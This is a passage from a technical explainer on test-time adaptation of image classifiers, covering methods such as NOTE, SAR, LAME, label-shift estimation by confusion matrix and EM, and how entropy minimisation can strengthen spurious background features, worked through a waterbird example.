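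The second part is a memory of 64 images, which NOTE keeps balanced across the *predicted* classes. When the memory is full, an image from an under-represented class replaces a random one from the most common class. NOTE uses the stored images instead of the latest batch for its entropy steps and for slowly updating the underlying statistics. During a long run of aeroplanes, it therefore still learns from stored images of other classes.

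With both parts, the error was 21.1% on the class-ordered stream and 20.1% on the shuffled one. Either part alone gave most of the improvement on the ordered stream, with an error of 24.6% for the image-by-image normalisation and 27.5% for the memory. NOTE also lowered the error from 12.3% to 10.9% on real sequences of driving images with simulated rain, while Tent raised it to 39.6%. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) similarly combines slowly changing statistics with a class-balanced memory.

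Gong and colleagues put the new normalisation layers into the network before training it, so an engineer cannot simply add the full method to a finished model. The balanced memory suits a stream whose classes even out in the long run. During a lasting migration, it would protect the model from skewed batches but discard the useful information that most birds are now waterbirds. This would explain why NOTE gained nothing from the imbalance in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark.

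### Removing batch normalisation

Some networks don't use batch statistics. Group normalisation computes a mean and variance over groups of channels within each image. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, also works within a single input. Other images in the batch cannot affect either, so the error in the worked example does not arise.

Entropy minimisation can still make these networks collapse, and Niu and colleagues traced this to noisy images that produced very large gradients. Skipping images with high entropy removes many of these, and SAR also tries to make the model less sensitive to the rest. To do this it looks for parameters $\theta$ where the entropy $H$ stays low even after a small disturbance $\epsilon$:

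$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} H(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the disturbance. In practice, SAR takes a small step in the direction that raises the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. If the entropy is low across a whole neighbourhood, one misleading update is less likely to change the model drastically.

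Niu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C images sorted by class, which mainly changes their order, because every class still appears. On such a stream, a 50-layer network with group normalisation scores 30.6% without adaptation, 24.7% with Tent and 36.3% with SAR. Tent's loss of about six points is much smaller than the collapses in batch-normalised networks, so changing the normalisation fixes one of the two failures. A method that learns from its own predictions still needs protection against the other.

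### Why LAME gains from one-class batches

LAME leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its output probabilities. The idea, from *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, is that images with similar features should get similar labels. Write $q_{ik}$ for the network's probability that image $i$ belongs to class $k$, and $w_{ij}$ for the similarity between images $i$ and $j$. LAME repeatedly updates its own probabilities $z_{ik}$ by

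$$z_{ik}\ \propto\ q_{ik}\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

The factor $q_{ik}$ keeps the answer close to the network's prediction, and the exponential favours the classes of the image's neighbours. Suppose the network gives a picture of a car a 40% probability of "car" and 60% of "lorry". Its five nearest neighbours each have a similarity of 1, and LAME currently labels four of them "car" and one "lorry". The weight for "car" is $0.4\,e^4\approx 21.8$ and the weight for "lorry" is $0.6\,e^1\approx 1.6$, so the probability of "car" rises to 93%.

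When every image in the batch is a car and the network recognises most of them, the neighbours of each misclassified image are mostly classified correctly, so LAME corrects the error. On Vianna and colleagues' one-class ImageNet batches, LAME raised accuracy from 70.8% to 100%.

The gain depends on whether the most common prediction is correct. When tested only on healthy livers at the new hospital, Vianna and colleagues' ultrasound model was 34.6% accurate, so it labelled most of them "fatty". LAME extended that label to nearly all the images, which reduced accuracy to 0.6%. On fatty livers alone, the same shift towards the most common prediction raised accuracy from 96.6% to 100%.

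Batches with several classes are also risky, because an image's neighbours may belong to a different class. With ten ImageNet classes in a batch, LAME's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 10.0%, which is what a model would score if it gave every image the same one of those ten labels. Gong and colleagues saw much milder effects with batches of 64. LAME lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 36.2% when the images were ordered by class, and raised it to 44.1% when they were shuffled. Both comparisons suggest that LAME is a poor default unless an engineer knows that images of the same class arrive together, in which case it is useful.

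### Recent methods on sorted streams

The order of the classes barely affects several newer methods. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) tested them on a quantised vision transformer, which stored its numbers with only six bits each so that it could run on small devices. They used the same kind of sampler as Niu and colleagues to vary the order of ImageNet-C from fully shuffled to nearly sorted by class. The unadapted model scored about 47.6%.

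ZOA, which tunes the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers by trial and error instead of gradients, fell only from 52.8% on the shuffled stream to 52.1% on the nearly sorted one. NEO, which re-centres the features just before the final layer using an average over the whole stream, fell from 51.4% to 51.2%. Cha and colleagues' own method, QuAR, also uses averages over the whole stream, but to shift and rescale activations in the later layers towards their training means and standard deviations. It went from 54.6% to 54.7%.

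When Cha and colleagues changed this correction to estimate the statistics in the later layers from the current batch alone, the old failure returned. Accuracy was 52.4% on a shuffled stream, 42.4% when one class supplied about half of each batch, and 23.9% on a nearly sorted stream. Misleading batch means can therefore still harm a network without batch normalisation if the adaptation method reintroduces them.

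Some recent methods are also unstable. SPA, which trains the model to make consistent predictions on clean and disturbed copies of an image, reached 59.1% accuracy on a smaller shuffled test set, well above QuAR. On three nearly sorted streams it scored 53.9%, 47.9% and 56.1%, and for some kinds of blur its accuracy fell below 2%.

These results are good evidence that a well-designed method can cope with class order, but they don't show whether it can cope with a lasting change in class frequencies. Averaging over the whole stream works here because every class eventually appears about equally often, so the average approaches the right value. It also helps that ImageNet has 1,000 classes of 50 images each, so the average covers about a hundred classes after a tenth of a sorted stream, whereas on CIFAR-10 it would cover one. On the reserve, where nine tenths of the birds are waterbirds all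 season, the same average would settle at 1.6, and subtracting it would permanently bring back the 31% error.

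## Can a model estimate the new class frequencies and correct for them?

During the migration, the reserve's classifier should predict "waterbird" more readily while nine tenths of the birds are waterbirds. Bayes' rule gives the exact correction from the old and new class frequencies. This correction changes only the output probabilities, so the network can keep its training statistics and avoid the re-centring error. But the new frequencies are usually unknown, so an engineer has to estimate them from unlabelled pictures.

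### Reweighting the predictions

Write $p_s$ for probabilities in the source and $p_t$ for those in the target. Under label shift the look of each class stays the same, so $p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y)$. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, apply Bayes' rule to both sides:

$$\frac{p_s(y\mid x)\,p_s(x)}{p_s(y)}=\frac{p_t(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)}{p_t(y)}$$

Solving for $p_t(y\mid x)$ leaves a factor $p_s(x)/p_t(x)$, which is the same for every class and cancels once the probabilities add up to one:

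$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,p_s(y\mid x)}{\sum_c \dfrac{p_t(c)}{p_s(c)}\,p_s(c\mid x)}$$

The correction therefore multiplies each predicted probability by the target prior over the source prior, then rescales the results.

Suppose waterbirds go from 50% of the birds to 90%, and the model gives a picture a 0.30 probability of being a waterbird. The ratios of new to old frequency are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for waterbirds and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for landbirds. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.54 for waterbird and 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 for landbird. Dividing by their sum makes the corrected probability of a waterbird 0.54/0.68, or about 0.79, so the prediction changes from "landbird" to "waterbird".

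With these priors, the corrected classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever the original probability is above 10%. In the one-feature example, that puts the threshold at −0.55, the best position for the new mix. The probabilities for clear pictures hardly change, since an original probability of 0.1% rises only to 0.9%. The benefit therefore depends on how many pictures are unclear.

A more extreme shift can overturn confident predictions. Suppose ten classes were equally common in training, but 99% of the images in the test stream are aeroplanes and the other nine classes share the rest equally. If the model gives an image a 1% probability of "aeroplane" and 99% of "ship", the correction raises "aeroplane" to 90%. This result is right if the model's probabilities and the class frequencies are both right, but small errors in either can change it greatly.

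### Estimating the mix from a confusion matrix

The obvious estimate is the share of pictures that the model labels "waterbird", but this includes the model's mistakes. Suppose that on labelled source pictures a classifier recognises 90% of waterbirds and mistakes 20% of landbirds for waterbirds. In the target it labels 76% of the pictures "waterbird". If the true share is $\pi$, then

$$0.90\,\pi+0.20\,(1-\pi)=0.76$$

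which gives $\pi=0.56/0.70=80\%$.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed this old idea for modern classifiers with any number of classes. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that the classifier predicts class $i$ for an image of class $j$, and let $\hat q$ hold the shares of its predictions in the target. Then

$$\hat q=C\,\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=C^{-1}\hat q$$

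An engineer measures this table of error rates, the confusion matrix, on labelled source images kept out of training. The rates are the same on the target data because the classifier is fixed and images of each class look the same as in the source data. The classifier doesn't need to be unbiased, accurate or well calibrated, because the matrix accounts for its errors.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true class frequencies as the data grow, under three conditions:

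- The appearance of each class, $p(x\mid y)$, is the same in the source and the target.
- Every class in the target also occurs in the source.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, so no class produces a pattern of predictions that a mixture of other classes could also produce.

Together these conditions make the new class frequencies identifiable. The third condition fails if, for example, the classifier labels 60% of waterbirds and 60% of landbirds "waterbird". It then predicts "waterbird" for 60% of birds whatever the true class frequencies are, so more data would not help to estimate them. When all three conditions hold, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the shares of predicted labels have changed, so a standard statistical test on the predictions can detect label shift.

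Identifiability is a statement about unlimited data, and real batches are small. In the 80% example, chance alone would make an estimate from 64 pictures vary with a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points. Lipton and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated ratios $w_i=p_t(i)/p_s(i)$. For $n$ labelled source images, $m$ target images, $k$ classes and a constant $a$, with high probability,

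$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{a}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is small when the classifier can hardly separate some of the classes. Even for a perfect classifier, $\sigma$ is no larger than the source share of the rarest class, which is 0.1 for ten equal classes and 0.001 for a thousand. The factor $1/\sigma^2$ is therefore at least a hundred for ten classes and at least a million for a thousand. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, but it suggests that estimating the frequencies of a thousand classes takes far more data than estimating those of ten.

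Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. In an example from Sipka and colleagues, a classifier is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and labels every image in a test set as the first class. The formula gives shares of 133% and −33%, because the classifier should label about 20% of images as the second class even when all of them belong to the first. Sipka and colleagues avoid this by searching only valid class shares for those that make the observed predictions most probable. The best methods in their comparison raised accuracy by 1.1% on a task with training images from the web and by 3.4% on plant species, both with naturally uneven classes.

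### Estimating the mix by expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the predicted probabilities themselves and needs no confusion matrix. Saerens and colleagues proposed the procedure in 2002. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe it as two alternating steps, starting from the source prior. The E-step corrects the prediction for every image $x_k$ with the current estimate $\pi$:

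$$r_k(i)=\frac{\dfrac{\pi_i}{p_s(i)}\,p_s(i\mid x_k)}{\sum_j\dfrac{\pi_j}{p_s(j)}\,p_s(j\mid x_k)}$$

The M-step averages the corrected predictions over all $N$ images to get the next estimate:

$$\pi_i\leftarrow\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}r_k(i)$$

Suppose the two classes were equally common in training and the model classifies ten new pictures. It gives six a 95% probability of showing a waterbird, two 60% and two 10%. The average, 71%, becomes the new estimate of the waterbird frequency. Correcting the ten original predictions with this estimate raises their average to 79%. Repeating the correction with 79% gives 82%, and the estimate settles at about 85%.

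The procedure looks for the class frequencies that make the observed images most probable. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this objective is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a lower peak. The estimate can still be wrong if the network's probabilities are wrong, and neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the right probability of "waterbird" for a picture under the source prior is 0.30, but the network gives 0.05. With the 90/10 prior, the correction then produces 0.32 instead of 0.79, and the picture keeps the label "landbird".

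The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of the network's raw scores $z_i$ by the same number $T$. This makes the predictions less extreme but cannot reliably correct a network that overrates one class in particular. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds an adjustment $b_i$ for each class:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_i/T+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T+b_j}}$$

An engineer fits $T$ and the $b_i$ on labelled source images kept out of training. Alexandari and colleagues also show that the source prior in the formula should be the model's *average prediction* on these images, not the share of true labels. If a model gives waterbirds an average probability of 55% on balanced data, the engineer should enter 55%, because entering 50% would make EM find a shift where there is none. With these changes, EM outperformed confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR images and retinal scans.

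A recent comparison shows how much calibration matters. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, drew uneven class mixes from CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.1$ and measured the squared error of the estimated ratios $w_i$, in thousandths. With 2,500 labelled images for calibration, the results were:

| Estimator | Squared error (thousandths) |
|---|---|
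| Counting predictions | 50.1 |
| Confusion matrix, uncalibrated | 5.3 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 14.1 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 9.5 |
| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 3.2 |
| EM, separate scale and bias for each class | 0.9 |

The paper's own method, LEIP, reached 0.8 with the last kind of calibration. It accepts the most confident predictions first, then updates the prior one image at a time as it processes the rest.

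Good estimates did not improve the classifier much, however. When Zhang, Batista and Kanhere used the estimated ratios to correct predictions, accuracy rose slightly at $\alpha=0.1$ and did not change significantly under milder shifts. Average recall (the share of each class that the model recognises, averaged over the classes) fell significantly at $\alpha=0.1$. The one-feature example also shows this trade-off, since moving the threshold to −0.55 halves the overall error but raises the error on landbirds from 2.3% to 7.3%. A warden who wants to find the few remaining landbirds might therefore do better without the correction.

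### When the pictures change as well

Both estimators assume that each class looks the same as before. Suppose 80% of the birds really are waterbirds, but blur has lowered the classifier's recognition rate for them from 90% to 70%. Its error rate on landbirds is still 20%. The share of pictures it labels "waterbird" is now

$$0.80\times0.70+0.20\times0.20=0.60$$

and the old confusion matrix turns this into an estimate of $(0.60-0.20)/0.70=57\%$. More pictures would only make the estimate settle more firmly on 57%. The correction can even go in the wrong direction. If waterbirds had risen from 50% to 55% under the same blur, the estimate would be 39%, and the correction would make the model less likely to answer "waterbird".

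Recomputing normalisation statistics to repair the blur creates another problem, because re-centring can make a batch of only waterbirds look balanced. Jang and Chung saw a similar effect on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. As the imbalance grew to 20 to 1, the average prediction correctly moved away from an even split. Beyond 50 to 1 it moved back, because the individual predictions had become so uncertain, and the most extreme batches looked balanced when judged by the average prediction alone.

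Methods for simultaneous shifts therefore need extra information, such as labelled source data, an assumed class mix or the order in which images arrive.

### Practising on labelled source data

*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a small network that adjusts the last part of a classifier to suit an estimated class mix. The classifier starts out trained on data with uneven class frequencies. Before deployment, the adapter is trained on the labelled source data under three simulated mixes: the original one, an even one, and one in which the common classes become rare and the rare ones common. It learns to rescale the final features and change the classifier's weights for each mix. During use, the adapter estimates the mix from a running average of the predictions, while Tent or another method handles the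 change in the images.

Park and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with a 100-to-1 imbalance and tested on corrupted images with seven class mixes. Average accuracy was 45.1% without adaptation, 49.2% with Tent and 55.2% with Tent plus the adapter. With NOTE's image-by-image normalisation, the adapter raised accuracy from 62.8% to 72.6%. The normalisation made a large difference on the mix furthest from the training data, where Tent plus the adapter scored 30.3%, below the unadapted model's 33.9%, while NOTE's normalisation plus the adapter scored 71.6%.

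The adapter also outperformed a direct correction of the outputs. When Park and colleagues adjusted the raw scores with the estimated mix, and kept NOTE's normalisation and the entropy steps, average accuracy was only 59.5%. But the adapter cannot represent every possible class mix, because it reduces the mix to a single number for how far it leans towards the classes that were common in training. If the training classes were equally common, the adapter's three practice mixes would be identical.

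Jang and Chung's method, DART, trains on a wider range of class mixes. After ordinary training, they draw many labelled source batches with random class proportions, run them through a network with recomputed normalisation statistics, and train a small module to correct the predictions. The module receives the batch's average prediction and a measure of how confident the individual predictions are. The confidence measure helps it distinguish a balanced batch from an extremely uneven one.

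For each batch, the module produces a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, and replaces the raw scores $z$ with $zW+b$. Ordinary prior correction is the special case where $W$ is the identity matrix and $b_i=\log\big(p_t(i)/p_s(i)\big)$. The matrix also lets DART undo the confusions between similar classes that re-centring causes. These confusions look much the same across types of corruption, so the module can learn them from clean images, without training on blurred or noisy ones.

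On corrupted CIFAR-10 images with a 100-to-1 class imbalance, DART raised BN_Adapt's accuracy from 67.0% to 85.1%, compared with 71.4% for the unadapted model. It left accuracy on balanced data unchanged at 85.2%. Accuracy on the imbalanced data fell to 80.7% when DART used only $b$, and to 81.9% without the confidence measure.

The results are worse with more classes. Jang and Chung tested a variant, DART-split, on streams in which each class is the most common in turn. At the most extreme imbalance on corrupted ImageNet images, it raised accuracy from 3.4% to 8.2%, but the unadapted model scored 18.1%. Even training with labels did not make up for the accuracy lost by recomputing the statistics.

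### Calibrating tables of data

*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies prior correction to tables, such as medical or credit records, where label shift is common. It first calibrates each prediction with a network that compares the columns of the current batch with their source averages. It then estimates the class mix from the current batch and a running average of earlier batches. It outputs the average of the calibrated prediction and its prior-corrected version, which reduces the effect of errors in the estimated mix. AdapTable does not change the underlying model, so it also works with decision trees. It needs a trained calibrator, the source class frequencies and the source average of every column.

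On a set of home-equity credit applications, AdapTable raised balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) from 53.2% to 65.8%, while Tent lowered it to 51.2%. On records of lead exposure in children, the starting model scored 50.0%, no better than chance, and AdapTable reached 69.2%. AdapTable gained less than two percentage points on voting records and hospital readmissions.

Kim and colleagues also report an "oracle" version, which raised the score on the credit data from 63.7 to 90.1. This oracle has perfect confidence values, not the true class frequencies. Its confidence is high for correct predictions and low for incorrect ones, which nearly reveals the answer when there are only two classes. The result therefore exaggerates how much ordinary calibration could achieve.

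### Using the order of the stream

The class frequencies can also change from one picture to the next. If a camera has just recorded a flock of ducks, the next bird is probably a duck, however common ducks are over the whole season. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) introduced OATTA, which estimates a separate prior for every input from the one before it.

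OATTA keeps a table $A$ of how often each class follows each other class, which it learns from consecutive predictions, giving confident ones more weight. If $p_{t-1}$ holds the corrected probabilities for the previous input and $q_t$ the model's raw prediction for the current one, then

$$\pi_t=A^{\top}p_{t-1},\qquad p_t(k)\propto\frac{q_t(k)}{\rho(k)}\,\pi_t(k)$$

where $\rho$ is the source prior. This is the Bayes correction from above with a target prior that changes at every step. OATTA needs no source data, but it assumes that the training classes were equally common unless an engineer supplies their frequencies. If that assumption is wrong, the old frequencies stay in $q_t$ and distort the result.

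Across fifteen model-dataset pairs, including wildlife cameras, motion sensors, sleep recordings and social media posts, OATTA raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. In controlled streams of CIFAR-10-type images, the gain grew with the chance that the next image belonged to the same class. When that chance was 98%, OATTA improved five different baselines by 12.2 points on average, but when the images were in random order, it lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points. An optional gate, which returns to the raw predictions when the order contains little information, reduced the gain to 6.4 points and the loss to 0.15.

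The starting model also has to be reasonably good. On corrupted images, a line fitted to the results for 15 types of corruption showed OATTA breaking even when the starting model's accuracy was 48.2%. Below that, OATTA made results worse because it learned its table from too many wrong predictions. These controlled tests also provide little evidence about lasting changes in class frequencies, such as those caused by a migration, because the sequences were designed to keep the classes equally common in the long run.

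### Setting the class mix of the pseudo-labels

SCALAR, introduced in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026), is meant to stop the model from collapsing onto a few classes, without estimating the new class frequencies. It keeps the last 1,024 predictions and adjusts their class totals to match a chosen mix, which is even by default. If "duck" holds 30% of the total probability and its target is 10%, SCALAR divides every "duck" probability by three, scales the other classes to their own targets, and then rescales each image's probabilities to add up to one. After several rounds, the class totals approximately match the target. The model then trains on the adjusted predictions as pseudo-labels, but SCALAR does not directly correct the model's answers.

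An even target doesn't match the class frequencies in some of the paper's streams. Amar and Lindenbaum used corrupted ImageNet images, with 100 from each of 50 frequent classes and one from each of the other 950, so the frequent classes made up 84% of the data. The frequent classes changed with each type of corruption. With fast updates, ordinary teacher-student training collapsed in two of three runs and averaged 13.2% accuracy, while SCALAR with the even target never collapsed and averaged 51.9%. With slow updates, where ordinary training was already stable, the even target lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%.

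SCALAR needs only a target class mix, not source data. A wrong target can evidently help when the model would otherwise collapse, but it hurts when the model is already learning without collapsing.

### How much would the true class frequencies add?

For comparison, two of these papers tested their methods with the true class frequencies, which nobody would know in practice. The table shows accuracy on corrupted images, with the SCALAR figures converted from error rates.

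| Method and test | Estimated or assumed mix | True mix |
|---|---|---|
| Label Shift Adapter, CIFAR-10-C, average of seven mixes | 72.6% (estimated) | 73.9% |
| Label Shift Adapter, CIFAR-10-C, balanced classes | 63.3% (estimated) | 69.6% |
| Label Shift Adapter, ImageNet-C, average of seven mixes | 38.5% (estimated) | 38.8% |
| SCALAR, 50 frequent classes that change, fast updates | 51.9% (assumed even) | 53.9% |
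| SCALAR with EATA, the same 50 frequent classes throughout | 50.0% (assumed even) | 56.1% |
| SCALAR with EATA, only 50 classes present, fast updates, last of five passes | 47.1% (assumed even) | 62.7% |

The gap for the Label Shift Adapter is usually small. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the estimates are accurate, because the adapter condenses the class frequencies into one number and so cannot make much use of a more detailed estimate. On balanced data the gap is more than six points, which shows that the estimate can still be seriously wrong. Park and colleagues did not test whether a different estimator would close this gap.

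Giving SCALAR the true class mix helps more when the imbalance lasts longer. It added two points when the frequent classes kept changing and six when the same 50 classes dominated more than 400,000 images. When the other 950 classes were absent, it added almost 16 points by the last pass, because an even target kept assigning pseudo-labels to classes that never appeared. EATA alone, with slower updates, reached 55.8% on this stream, compared with 51.3% when it used the even target.

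Amar and Lindenbaum did not try to estimate the class frequencies from the stream, so it is unknown how much of the six or sixteen points an estimate could recover. The estimate would have to come from the model's predictions on corrupted images. If the model recognised fewer waterbirds, there could be fewer of them in the stream, or the model could be missing more of them.

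## Why does adaptation strengthen a spurious correlation?

Most adaptation methods train the classifier on its own predictions, which reinforces whatever features produced them. Under correlation shift, the classifier relies on the wrong features. On the inland reserve, for example, it calls a duck on grass a landbird because it learned to go by the background, and training on that prediction makes it rely on the background more. When only the class frequencies change, the classifier still relies on the right features, and an engineer can correct its outputs.

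### A duck on grass

Suppose the classifier uses two features, shape ($v_1$) and background ($v_2$). Each is +1 when it suggests a waterbird and −1 when it suggests a landbird. Shape has a weight of $w_1=1$ and background has a weight of $w_2=2$. The score is $a=w_1v_1+w_2v_2$, and the classifier predicts "waterbird" with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$.

A duck on water has features (1, 1), a score of 3 and a 95% probability of being a waterbird. A duck on grass has features (1, −1), so its score is $1-2=-1$ and its probability is 27%. The classifier calls it a landbird with 73% confidence.

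Tent lowers the entropy $H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. The chain rule gives its slope for each weight:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial w_i}=\log\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot p(1-p)\cdot v_i=-a\,p(1-p)\,v_i$$

With a learning rate of $\eta$, a step downhill is therefore

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,a\,p(1-p)\,v_i$$

The sign of $a$ is the model's own answer, so each step makes that answer more certain, whether it is right or wrong. Per unit of learning rate, the two ducks change the weights as follows:

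| Picture | Score | Change in shape weight | Change in background weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water (1, 1) | 3 | +0.136 | +0.136 |
| Duck on grass (1, −1) | −1 | −0.197 | +0.197 |
| Average of the two | | −0.031 | +0.166 |

Landbirds on land and on water are symmetric to these cases, so they produce the same changes. Reliance on the background therefore grows if all four kinds of picture are equally common. After ten such steps with a learning rate of 1, the shape weight is 0.52 and the background weight is 3.48. The model's probability that the duck on grass is a waterbird has fallen from 27% to 5%.

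Accuracy on these four kinds of picture is 50% before and after adaptation, but the model can now misclassify pictures it used to get right. A very clear view of a duck on grass, with a shape feature of 2.5, starts with a score of +0.5 and the correct label. After the ten steps, its score is −2.2 and the label is wrong.

Training on pseudo-labels has the same effect. If training treats "landbird" as the true label for the image of the duck on grass, the usual loss moves both weights by 0.27 in the directions shown in the table, while the image of the duck on water moves them by only 0.05.

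Tent adjusts the normalisation layers instead of changing the classifier's weights directly, but much the same argument applies. Suppose a scale $\gamma_i$, initially 1, multiplies each feature before it enters the score. The same derivation gives $\Delta\gamma_i=\eta\,a\,p(1-p)\,w_iv_i$, which changes the effective weight $w_i\gamma_i$ in proportion to $w_i^2$, so the feature with the larger weight changes faster. For the duck on grass, the effective shape weight falls by 0.197 and the effective background weight rises by 0.786.

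*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feedback in medical imaging, where entropy minimisation tightens the existing clusters of predictions and so reinforces incorrect groupings. The paper studies models that predict some classes too often, and its remedy is to give each predicted class equal weight in the loss. This would not help in the duck example, because half the pictures contain water and the model already predicts each class half the time.

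### When the same steps remove the spurious feature

The direction of the change depends on the starting weights. With a shape weight of 2 and a background weight of 1, the duck on grass scores +1 and gets the right label. The same update raises the shape weight and lowers the background weight by 0.197 each, so entropy minimisation reduces reliance on the background.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version. The target data contain a spurious feature unrelated to the label, so it adds random variation to each score. The proof replaces entropy with the similar function $e^{-|a|}$ and rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step.

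If shape alone gives a picture a score of 3 and the background adds or subtracts 1, the average loss is $(e^{-4}+e^{-2})/2\approx0.077$, compared with $e^{-3}\approx0.050$ without the background. Lowering the loss therefore shrinks the background's weight. If shape gives a score of 0, the background cuts the loss from 1 to $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, so its weight grows. Whether the weight grows or shrinks overall depends on how many pictures the classifier can already classify by shape.

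Chen and colleagues show that the weight on the spurious feature shrinks to almost zero if the reliable feature separates the classes well and the starting classifier is fairly accurate on the target and does not rely heavily on the spurious feature. Their main theorem limits this reliance strictly, requiring the variance that the spurious feature adds to the score to be below a small constant, for which they suggest 0.03. They also give a counterexample in which the average loss starts low but the spurious weight still grows. In that example, the classifier is already so certain about most pictures that they barely affect the update, so a few uncertain pictures determine its direction.

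Their experiments show that a small increase in the strength of the spurious correlation can make self-training harmful. They trained networks to classify coloured digits into ten classes. The colour matched the class 95% of the time in training and was unrelated to it in the target data. Self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the colour matched 97% of the time in training, self-training lowered target accuracy from 72% to 67%.

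On photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender in training, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. However, the network also kept training on labelled source data, which test-time methods usually cannot do. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* describes the theorem's conditions as hard to meet in practice. That seems fair for correlations that reverse, as in ColoredMNIST, though the theorem shows that self-training does not inherently favour spurious features.

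### Which examples do harm?

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, which introduced a method called DeYO, has a condition for single examples. It sorts features by their correlation with the label. Some, like shape, predict the label in training and in the target. Others, like background, predict it in training but have a zero or negative correlation with it in the target. (Features with a negative correlation in training make up the remaining groups.)

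The paper calls an example *harmful* if adapting to it narrows the gap between the average scores of the two true classes. A step on example $x$ changes the score of any other example $x'$ by $\eta\,a\,p(1-p)\,v(x)\cdot v(x')$. Averaging this over each class and subtracting gives the condition for harm:

$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot(m_+-m_-)<0$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer, +1 or −1, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average features of the two true classes in the target. Suppose all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. Then $m_+=(1,0)$, $m_-=(-1,0)$ and their difference is (2, 0). The duck on grass, which the model calls a landbird, gives $-1\times2=-2$ and is harmful. The duck on water gives +2 and is helpful.

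Confidence affects the size of the step but not its sign, so adapting to a confident example can be harmful. Entropy depends only on the total score, and different features can produce the same total. With the original weights of 1 for shape and 2 for background, a duck with a shape feature of 2 on a neutral background and an unrecognisable bird on water, with features (0, 1), both score 2 and have a prediction entropy of 0.37. Adapting to the first example widens the gap between the classes. Adapting to the second leaves the gap unchanged if background and label are unrelated, and narrows it if their correlation has reversed.

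The derivation assumes a linear classifier that receives cleanly separated features, whereas a real network mixes shape and background in the same channels. The condition also describes a single step, and it concerns the gap between average scores, which can change without any change in accuracy. In the duck example, the gap falls from 2 to 1.04 over the ten steps while accuracy stays at 50%.

Another problem is that the paper's explanation of why *confident* examples do harm suits ColoredMNIST, where the spurious correlation reverses, better than Waterbirds, where it disappears. The explanation assumes all features lie between 0 and 1, and drops those that count against the prediction because they are usually close to zero when the model is confident. An example is then harmful if the background's contribution outweighs the shape's. But the background's contribution is negative only if its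 correlation with the label has reversed. In the Waterbirds test set the background's contribution is zero, so the shortened argument implies no harm. The exact condition still implies harm because it includes the evidence from shape that counted against the prediction.

Under the theory, a background also counts as a reliable feature if it still predicts the label, even if less well than in training. A model that kept relying on it as heavily as before would still make avoidable mistakes.

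### Confident mistakes in the worst group

The paper's main observation comes from Waterbirds. The paper sorted an unadapted 50-layer network's predictions by entropy and looked at the group where the network did worst. In that group, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. Heat maps of the image regions behind some very confident predictions showed that the network had focused on the bird in correct predictions and relatively more on the background in wrong ones.

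The two-feature model suggests why this happens. In a group where background and shape always conflict, the background pushes every score towards the wrong answer. A faint duck on grass, with a shape feature of 0.2, scores $0.2-2=-1.8$, so the model is wrong with 86% confidence. A clear duck on grass, with a shape feature of 2.2, scores +0.2, so the model is right with only 55% confidence. Correct answers in this group tend to have low confidence because the background cancels much of the shape's contribution to the score.

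The paper also measured how well entropy ranks the predictions in this group. It computed the error rate on the most confident fraction of images and averaged this over all possible fractions, which gave 56.3%. A random ranking would give roughly the group's overall error rate, which was 35% before adaptation and 46% after Tent, so choosing images by low entropy was apparently worse than choosing them at random.

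### Why filtering by confidence does not help

EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, introduced, adapts only to images whose entropy is below a threshold $E_0$ and gives the more confident of these a larger weight:

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}e^{\,E_0-H(x)} & \text{if } H(x)<E_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

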